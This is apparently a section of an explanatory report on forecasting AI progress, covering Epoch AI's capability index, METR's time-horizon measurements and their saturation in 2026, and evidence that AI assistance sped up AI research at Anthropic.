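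Epoch AI also repeated the comparison of curves with the data prepared in different ways. One version used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two others used daily values, and one of these was designed so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same each time. Epoch AI then removed single models or blocks of data to see which other curves could easily have ranked first.

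The reasoning split performed best across the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Several of the accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate. The comparison is good evidence that a single straight line stopped working, but much weaker evidence about the more distant future. Curves that give similar forecasts for six months can differ enormously after five years, since the reasoning split implies a steady rate from now on while the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity.

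The comparison probably also gives the reasoning split an unfair advantage, because only that curve used each model's type, and Epoch AI knew by 2026 that this distinction had mattered. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have fitted a line to reasoning models, which did not yet exist. The result therefore helps explain the break but does not show that anyone could have predicted it.

The explanation for the change is also uncertain. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time that developers started using more reinforcement learning and more computing power to generate answers. Epoch AI cannot separate the effects of these changes and uses "reasoning" as a label for the whole group.

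Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, where the single line did best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change.

The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. Progress may have accelerated less on work that is harder to check. WeirdML provides little evidence about this, because a computer can check its tasks too.

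### Predictions of a slowdown or plateau

A forecaster can accept that progress sped up in 2024 and still expect the faster trend to end soon. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, estimated that time horizons had recently been doubling about every 3.5 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly only while it used a small share of their computing power.

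A slowdown of this kind would leave the earlier gains in place. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, time horizons would be about ten times as long as if they had kept doubling every seven months. If growth then returned to the old rate, that ratio would hold, so a forecaster who went back to the original line would keep predicting time horizons that were too short.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, went further and argued that a plateau was about as well supported as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

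$$h(d)=\frac{\gamma}{1+e^{-(\delta_1 d+\delta_2)}}$$

Here *h* is the time horizon, *d* is the release date and *γ* is the ceiling. The constants *δ*₁ and *δ*₂ set the steepness and timing of the rise. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling. Ge and colleagues estimated that the curve reached this point on 6 June 2025. The longest horizons around that date were between 90 and 110 minutes, so the fitted ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes.

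The fit used 15 models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and left out Claude Opus 4.5, which appeared five days later. Opus 4.5's estimated horizon of 289 minutes was above the ceiling, but its wide confidence interval included values below it. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, was much stronger evidence against the ceiling, because even the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was well above it.

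The sigmoid had looked convincing partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured its errors. They minimised squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the time horizon. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes, so a prediction twice as high is only 5 minutes off. A 10% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 16 minutes, which counts about nine times as much after squaring. The fit therefore depended almost entirely on the latest models, and the years of steady doubling before them had little effect on it. The average squared error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential curve, but METR had not tried to minimise errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

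Kwa and colleagues had already objected to fitting sigmoids to data that show no sign of levelling off, because the early part of a sigmoid looks almost exactly like an exponential. A sigmoid is 5% below its initial exponential when it reaches 5% of its ceiling, 10% below at 10% of the ceiling, and 50% below at the halfway point. Individual time horizons scatter by nearly a factor of two, so a forecaster could not reliably detect a coming plateau until the curve was about halfway to its ceiling.

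By the same argument, the later data rule out a ceiling of 200 minutes but not every plateau. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would still look exponential at 12 hours. Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they have a good case for that.

They also proposed a more detailed model, in which reasoning multiplies the abilities of an underlying base model:

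$$h=\gamma_1\,b(d)\,\left[1+\gamma_2\,r(d)\right]$$

Here *b* is the quality of the base model and *r* is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning. The constants *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ set the size of each contribution. The average squared error was 204 when both *b* and *r* were sigmoids, compared with 2,875 when both were exponentials. Ge and colleagues estimated that base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Without another breakthrough of similar size, progress would then level off.

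Ge and colleagues support this idea with a proof about several technologies whose effects multiply and which mature one after another. Each technology follows a sigmoid, but their product keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one passes its inflection point. Exponential growth can therefore last a long time and still end suddenly. But the simplified model in the proof cannot explain the break in 2024. A sigmoid's percentage growth rate only falls, and the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, so the product's growth rate can only fall too. The model they fitted to the data avoids this problem because it adds a reasoning term that was absent before late 2024.

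Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until July 2026 and then levels off. However, both curves were too low even before they separated. Even if we start from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in the fit, a seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of only about 3.5 hours by February 2026, which is below the entire confidence interval for Opus 4.6.

### Has the faster trend continued?

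Epoch AI updated its analysis with ECI data from 1 September 2026. The trend line for record-setting reasoning models rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The non-reasoning rate is lower than the 8.3 points a year in Epoch AI's first analysis, which used a different selection of models and included some from before GPT-4. The next table compares five of the record-setting models with the two lines, extending the non-reasoning line at its past rate.

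| Model | Release date | ECI | Reasoning trend | Non-reasoning trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | 134.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | 138.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 | 140.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 142.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 143.7 |

All 13 record-setting reasoning models were within 2.2 points (about eight weeks of progress) of their line. The line was fitted to these same models, which makes the close fit less impressive. Epoch AI also counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so from then on the split depends only on release date.

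Greenblatt's alternative of a jump at o3 was reasonable for time horizons in August 2025, but the longer ECI record does not fit a brief boost followed by the old rate. In September 2024, the reasoning line started 4.7 points above the older one, a lead equal to almost nine months of progress at the old rate. If growth had then returned to that rate, the best score in June 2026 would have been about 148, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The initial jump accounts for only about a quarter of its lead over the old trend, and faster growth since then accounts for nearly all the rest.

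Models from 2026 provide a fairer test of Epoch AI's first analysis, which ended in December 2025. That analysis found growth of 15.5 points a year after the break, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. From GPT-5.2 Pro in December to Claude Fable 5 in June, the record rose at a rate of 15.0 points a year, well within that interval.

None of the models in Epoch AI's data from the following two months, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in July, beat Claude Fable 5. By 13 August, 65 days had passed without a new record, slightly longer than any gap since March 2025, and the best score was 2 points below the trend. Growth since December averaged 11.0 points a year up to that date, compared with 15.0 up to June.

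The two-month pause is weak evidence of a slowdown. Records rise in steps, so growth always looks slowest just before a new record. The trend is also inside the confidence intervals for both July models. The pause began within days of the inflection point that Ge and colleagues had predicted for reasoning, but two months is far too short to confirm their forecast. In 2026, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, which is evidence against a slowdown.

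Epoch AI's forecast provides a standard for judging the models of late 2026. For a record-setting model released on 19 November 2026, the central forecast is an ECI score of 168.3, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.7 to 174.4. Epoch AI calculated this interval by refitting the trend to 500 resampled versions of the ECI and adding the usual scatter of models around the line. A new record of 164 would fall just below the interval, while a score of 168 would mean that the faster trend had continued through the pause.

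## When benchmarks can no longer measure the best models

A forecaster can test a trend only if the measurements behind it are reliable. During 2026, METR's time horizon estimates became unreliable for the best AI models because those models could do many of the longest tasks in the test. A measurement problem can look like a speed-up or a slowdown, so forecasters have to rule it out before concluding that the trend has changed.

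### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR gives each AI model about 230 tasks, most of them several times, and marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives exactly one half when *t* equals *h*. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Solving the formula for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

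$$t_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The 80% horizon is therefore *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons at about 12 hours for 50% success and 70 minutes for 80%, which implies a *β* of about 0.6. The fitted curve gives these chances of success.

| Time the task takes people | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
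| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

None of METR's tasks took longer than 30 hours, so the data covered the upper half of this curve but very little of the lower half.

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate across tasks therefore doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on each one. Repeating the same tasks adds little information, so METR needs more long tasks to measure a better AI model.

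### How the measurement deteriorated in 2026

In January 2026 METR enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A few weeks later it added a result for Opus 4.6, with the 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours given in the first section. The top of that interval is 2.5 doublings above the estimate, and the bottom is 1.2 doublings below it. This asymmetry is a sign of saturation, because the results can show that an AI model handles tasks of several hours but provide little evidence of its upper limit. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours and reported that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once.

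On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The larger test had been in use for just over three months.

When a time horizon is longer than the longest tasks in the test, its estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. If an AI model solves 80% of 30-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 30 × 4^(1/*β*) hours, where *β* is the steepness of the curve. That is about 300 hours if *β* is 0.6 and 140 hours if *β* is 0.9. The test has no tasks long enough to show which value is right.

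### What METR found when it varied its own analysis

In March 2026 METR published a study of how much its results depended on statistical choices. It had just corrected a mistake in its original fit, which included regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values. The penalty made every curve too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong AI models and lowered those of weak ones. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%, or about 0.3 doublings, and changed earlier ones less. If such an error grew from zero to 0.3 doublings over a year in which horizons doubled three times, growth would look about 11% faster than it was.

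Another problem is that failures on very easy tasks can raise the estimated 50% horizon. The fit penalises a failure ten times as heavily if the curve gave the AI model a 99.9% chance of success as it does if the curve gave it 50%. Fitting these unexpected failures makes the curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, it fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this imaginary record was better than the real one.

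A few tasks also had a large influence on the estimate. About 15% of the tasks are public, and removing them cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.5 succeeded at most half the time and Opus 4.6 at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the result mainly shows how noisy a small set of tasks is.

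The choice of tasks greatly affects the apparent speed of progress. With all tasks included, the horizon's doubling time between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is about two months. Without the public tasks, and with Opus 4.5's horizon kept at five hours, it is nearly five months.

The task lengths are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are the most likely to have overestimated lengths, which inflates the horizons of the best AI models. To correct for this, METR added noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is very uncertain, because adding as much noise as the data already contain could leave the horizon unchanged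 or raise it by 150%.

### A test for saturation

METR's results suggest a general way to check a benchmark. A forecaster can analyse the same data in several reasonable ways and see how much the estimates differ for each AI model. If they differ little for older models but a lot for the newest, the benchmark no longer provides enough information about the newest.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Effect on earlier ones |
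|---|---|---|
| Remove the mistaken penalty | Down by up to 20% | Smaller |
| Use another reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% | Usually smaller |
| Leave out public tasks | Down 40% for Opus 4.6 | Mostly within 5–10% |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | Down 10–15% | Smaller |
| Correct for noisy task lengths | Down 36% for Opus 4.6 | Little effect before Opus 4.5 |

By this standard, the time horizon was already running out of data in March, two months before METR's notice.

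The changes also mostly lower the estimated horizons. Random errors would raise some horizons and lower others, but an error that raises only the newest horizons makes the trend steeper. Leaving out public tasks and correcting for noise together lower Opus 4.6's horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes, 1.2 doublings below the published figure. In the worked example from the first section, a real speed-up produced a gap of 1.3 doublings after a year. The analyst's choices could therefore create or hide most of the evidence for such a speed-up.

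METR still thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the analysis does, and most of the alternative estimates fall within the published intervals. A forecaster who used the whole interval for Opus 4.6, rather than treating the central estimate as precise, would not have been badly misled.

Analyses that share an assumption can agree even if the measurement is unsound. For example, METR's main curves are all based on the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it.

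### Does each doubling represent the same gain?

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to test whether task difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people need. They replaced the logarithm with a spline, a flexible curve whose shape is fitted to the data. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

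Nguyen and Fithian's models predicted success on unseen task families better than the standard approach on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their horizon estimates moved outside METR's 95% intervals. They also found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts either all passed or all failed, whereas independent attempts would have produced about 60%. One of Nguyen and Fithian's models allows for this by giving less weight to repeated attempts.

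A flat region, where difficulty rises slowly with task length, can create a false break in the trend. Suppose an AI developer's models improve at a constant rate, and their horizon normally doubles every six months. If difficulty rises only a quarter as fast as usual between 2 and 30 minutes, the horizon will double every six weeks in that range and cross it in about six months. A forecaster would see a sharp acceleration and then a sharp slowdown, even though the models improved at the same rate throughout.

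The flat region probably didn't cause the change in slope in 2024, although the best horizons were crossing this range at the time, between GPT-4 in 2023 and o3 in April 2025. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of each AI model's ability without converting them into human time, the points almost matched METR's horizons after rescaling. METR's straight-line assumption apparently smoothed over the flat region, so its chart may reflect ability better than task length.

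Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could level off or rise steeply again among tasks longer than 30 hours, and that checks which assume a straight line would miss this. They recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty against the time it takes humans whenever a benchmark adds longer tasks.

### Why the doubling time is more reliable than the horizon

Some errors in task length do little damage to a trend. Suppose the recorded length is *c* × *t^γ* when the true length is *t*. The recorded horizon *h*′ is then related to the true one by

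$$\ln h'=\ln c+\gamma\ln h$$

The constant *c* raises or lowers every horizon by the same factor and doesn't change the doubling time. The exponent *γ* multiplies the growth rate, so a *γ* of 0.9 makes growth look 10% slower. Neither creates a break, because each scales the slopes before and after any date equally. A false break requires an error that changes with task length in some other way, as in the flat region, or that affects only some AI models.

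ErnestScribbler's reanalysis from November 2026 suggests that most errors in the human times act like *c*, since they move the horizons a lot but barely change the doubling time. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' intervals by 14%.

METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, though this is untested. If so, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, which would affect *γ*, and true horizons would be growing faster than measured. The noise in the longest tasks has the opposite effect. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test for differences in skill.

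The robust doubling time also describes only the range that the tasks cover, so it can't show whether the rate continues at horizons nobody can measure.

### Gregory Lewis's objection to claims of acceleration

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic problem in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals, because every score measures something related to capability but not identical to it. Temperature does have equal intervals, since one degree Celsius is the same increase anywhere on the thermometer. Without them, statements such as "AI is improving exponentially" or "this model was a big leap" have no clear meaning.

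The next table shows why this matters for acceleration. It describes five imaginary AI models, released at equal intervals, on three scales. The last column uses METR's formula with a *β* of 0.6.

| Release | Horizon | Doublings since the first | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 hours | 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 4 hours | 2 | 70% |
| 4 | 8 hours | 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 16 hours | 4 | 84% |

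Progress speeds up when measured in hours, is steady when measured in doublings, and slows down when measured by success on one-hour tasks. All three scales rank the AI models in the same order, and we can't tell from the data which scale represents capability itself.

This is a strong objection to claims that capability in general has accelerated gradually. A forecaster can avoid it by making claims about a specific measure. For example, a prediction of a 24-hour horizon by December can turn out to be wrong regardless of what an hour of horizon is worth. The statistical tests in the earlier sections also remain valid, but they detect changes in a score's growth, not whether the score matters.

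The objection also applies less to sudden breaks than to gradual ones. If the growth rate abruptly doubles on one scale, it doubles at the same moment on any smoothly related scale, because converting between the scales multiplies the rates just before and just after the break by the same factor. The exception is a scale that bends sharply relative to the first.

Forecasters can look for such a bend by comparing developers. A bend in the scale affects each developer when its models reach a particular score, while a new training method that spreads quickly affects developers at about the same date, whatever their scores. The comparison is imperfect because developers who are behind may also adopt new methods late.

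### METR's update of November 2026

METR responded to saturation by adding harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results on 20 November. The new tasks include more open-ended work and some tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old test.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's earlier chart showed a doubling about every four months, but the difference isn't good evidence of a further speed-up. Over a year, the horizon would grow tenfold at the new rate and eightfold at the old one, a gap of a third of a doubling. Individual models vary around the trend by more than that, and experts'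 estimates of a task's length are typically off by more, too.

Results were weaker on tasks that require judgment. Besides the failed evaluation designs mentioned in the first section, Newsroom America reports that AI models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have still improved at designing evaluations. Newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

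Such grades can be ranked, but the gaps between them have no fixed size, so a forecaster can't calculate a doubling time from them. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain hard to establish. Forecasters therefore have precise trends for work that computers can check and only rough impressions of the rest, which may include the parts of AI research that are hardest to automate.

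### Why AI does worse at work than on benchmarks

Automatic scoring explains part of the difference between benchmark results and useful work. METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt real software tasks. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, none was ready to merge into the project. Newer AI models have a milder form of the same problem. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six of them on work from Epoch AI. None of the six, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

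Data from inside AI companies also show a gap. OpenAI found that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The agents succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but fail on 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained AI model).

Naam (2026) uses such data to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the well-known forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do. Naam compares time horizons at 80% success. Extrapolating METR's measure from ECI scores gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI model on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 177 times the horizon at Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

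These ratios exaggerate a real gap. METR never measured the 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. At the slope fitted to Opus 4.6, it would imply a 50% horizon of about 270 hours, and even a *β* of 0.9 would imply 125 hours. Both are several times the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. The large ratios also compare the best AI model from any company with the ones used at OpenAI and Google. When Naam matched the AI models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

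The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. If OpenAI's agents succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 46% of tasks lasting about three hours, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. A 40-hour working week is about 18 times as long, which is still a large gap but much smaller than 133 times.

Naam discusses the objection that some work tasks may be impossible, for instance because the instructions are wrong or the idea can't succeed. Such tasks would greatly lower an 80% horizon. The table shows the effect on an AI model with a 12-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.6.

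| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 hours | 71 minutes |
| 10% | 8.3 hours | 23 minutes |
| 15% | 6.6 hours | 7 minutes |

If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an AI model can fail only one in seventeen of the remaining tasks and still reach 80% overall. A company could correct for this by having people attempt a random sample of the same tasks.

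How capable AI appears depends heavily on how capability is defined, as the companies' own descriptions show. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This can be compatible with a 12-minute horizon because the intern works under human direction, while the horizon requires success without help at least 80% of the time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports OpenAI's statement that its agents now do three days of work for every one that its human researchers do. A forecaster can't convert this ratio into a time horizon, because it measures the agents' total work rather than the length of the tasks they can finish. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026)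 concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but that people remain involved.

For a forecast, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. If horizons at work stayed a fixed factor below those on the benchmark and both doubled every 3.6 months, an 18-fold gap would delay any horizon by 15 months, and a 133-fold gap would delay it by 25 months. If horizons at work double more slowly than those on the benchmark, the delay keeps growing, and a forecast based on the benchmark gets worse even while the benchmark stays on trend.

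Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon for real work rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. However, OpenAI reports that its researchers are giving agents increasingly complex tasks. If tasks of the same length are becoming harder, the measured horizon will understate how quickly the agents are improving. To separate the two effects, a company would have to keep a fixed sample of old tasks and test each new AI model on it.

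## AI speeding up AI research: the 2026 evidence

AI can speed up AI research by saving researchers enough time, even if it doesn't match people at every research task. In November 2026 METR concluded that this was already happening at Anthropic, on a scale that well-known forecasters had considered very unlikely. The evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence about what caused it.

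### Why the inputs can change before the trend does

AI models improve because developers train them with more computing power and researchers find better methods. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains how progress could stay steady when humans did the research. New ideas kept getting harder to find, but companies roughly made up for this by hiring more people and buying more computing power. Once AI does part of the research, the supply of research labour also grows whenever the models improve, so that balance no longer holds.

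At first, the trend responds only weakly. Let *u* be the labour uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up everything a researcher does, and let *s* be the share of capability growth that comes from better methods. In a simple model that Cotra uses, labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, so methods improve √*u* times as fast. If computing power stays on its old trend, the overall acceleration is

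$$1-s+s\sqrt{u}$$

The table takes *s* as 0.5.

| Labour uplift | Speed of improvement in methods | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.1× | 1.07× |
| 2× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| 4× | 2× | 1.5× |
| 9× | 3× | 2× |
| 12× | 3.5× | 2.2× |

If AI makes researchers twice as fast, capabilities advance only about 20% faster. In the worked example at the end of the section on climate science, a forecaster couldn't detect a change that small even after two years. A company that measures its researchers' output could notice the doubling within months.

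Measures of labour uplift did rise early, but they disagree widely. In July 2026, four months before METR's assessment, Kwa inferred an uplift of more than two from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merged. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants said that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times but their speed by 3 times. AI can make a task much faster without adding much value, for example when people use it for work they would otherwise have skipped.

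Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI sped up their coding rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). A METR study had found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

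Lifland and colleagues argue that a rise in the uplift employees report is still informative unless their bias has grown too. But employees may exaggerate more as enthusiasm for AI grows, so forecasters should treat such a rise as a reason to look for better evidence.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, taking an unusually close look at Anthropic's data on training compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the METR team interviewed about 15 employees but didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

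METR's main public measure was the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two. The result depends on how the data are analyzed.

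| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, with the latest internal models | 1.9× |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without them | 1.7× |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4× |
| Range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1× to 2.9× |

Every version shows some acceleration, but 1.1 is close to no change. METR's overall judgement of roughly a doubling also rests on unpublished evidence.

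The lower figure for all developers and the higher one for Anthropic could both be correct, because a developer that starts behind and catches up improves faster than the frontier does. Epoch AI's public record is consistent with this. In the first half of 2026, the best ECI score rose no faster than the trend since 2024, so a forecaster who watched only that record would have seen no new break. But public models lag behind internal ones, so a recent speed-up might not show in the record yet.

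METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. This check depends on how fast compute grew, not on how much of it Anthropic had. If compute and better methods had each contributed half of the earlier growth, and training compute had been growing fourfold a year, compute would have had to grow 64-fold a year to double the overall rate of progress by itself. METR had data on training compute, and an increase that large would be hard to miss.

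METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica notes that METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The cause of the faster trend may therefore have changed while its slope stayed high, and forecasters can't detect that kind of change from residuals.

The public can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment discloses that, to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, notes that the redactions include the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.

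The measured speed-up covers well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and progress on less clearly defined work may have accelerated less. Chan and Huamani also mention METR's concern that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rate look higher. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. It understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but staff described "signs of life".

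Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. Its public August risk report said that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher value plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. When an estimate is this close to a threshold, a forecaster needs the number and its interval, not just a statement that it is below two.

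### Other explanations for the acceleration

The AECI might have jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models in spring 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that extra compute could explain the jump, so progress might slow again once compute returned to its trend. The paper also raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores. METR's finding on training compute is evidence against the compute explanation but has no bearing on the benchmark explanation.

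Anthropic's unreleased models help to distinguish a single jump from a steeper slope. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos, but that the internal models released to staff since then are not. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well, which would still be a large acceleration, though smaller than 1.9 times. Mythos can't have caused its own jump, because it could only speed up research on its successors.

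The size of the labour uplift it requires is a harder problem for the view that AI caused most of the speed-up. Cotra calculates that AI would have to make researchers about four to nine times as fast to double overall progress. The required uplift keeps rising because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra roughly estimates that it is now tenfold. Anthropic's staff reported a similar uplift, about twelvefold, in informal polls.

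Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds such figures implausible. Staff answered the polls with emoji reactions in Slack, a workplace chat program. Even a sevenfold uplift would imply, on Tadepalli's assumptions, that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers about trades like this, and the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, that implies an uplift of only about 1.3, which would make overall progress 10–12% faster. (The two figures aren't fully comparable, because they describe different companies and OpenAI's researchers were comparing the latest AI with an older model, not with having none.)

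Faster growth in experimental compute, the computing power used to test new ideas, could account for much of the difference. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experimental compute. In the simple model above, the labour uplift *u* is multiplied by the growth of experimental compute relative to its trend. If a company has three times as much experimental compute as the trend would give, a labour uplift of three is enough to double overall progress, instead of the nine needed on trend. Tadepalli thinks such growth is likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments.

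Whether AI would then have caused the acceleration depends partly on what counts as a cause, since Anthropic might have bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more effective. But a forecast still needs to distinguish acceleration that came from AI researchers from acceleration that came from extra compute, because a company can copy AI researchers far more easily than it can keep tripling its supply of chips.

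Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind caught up with its competitors in 2026, even though its own data showed less automation of research than METR found at Anthropic. That would be surprising if AI assistance now determined which company leads, but it is weak evidence because the gap has visibly closed only between public models.

Research may also have become more productive for a while, for example because developers were still finding easy gains from reinforcement learning. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) shows why this wouldn't entirely reassure people who worry about an intelligence explosion. In the feedback loop they worry about, better AI adds research labour, which increases total research effort, which in turn improves AI. If AI added little labour, the same effort must have produced more progress than expected, so the last link in the loop is stronger than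 it seemed. If AI added a lot of labour, it doubled progress without being held back by computing power, which counts against the view that compute is already a severe bottleneck. In either case, it remains unclear whether the loop could keep accelerating without more computing power.

### TasteVal: a break on one measure but not the other

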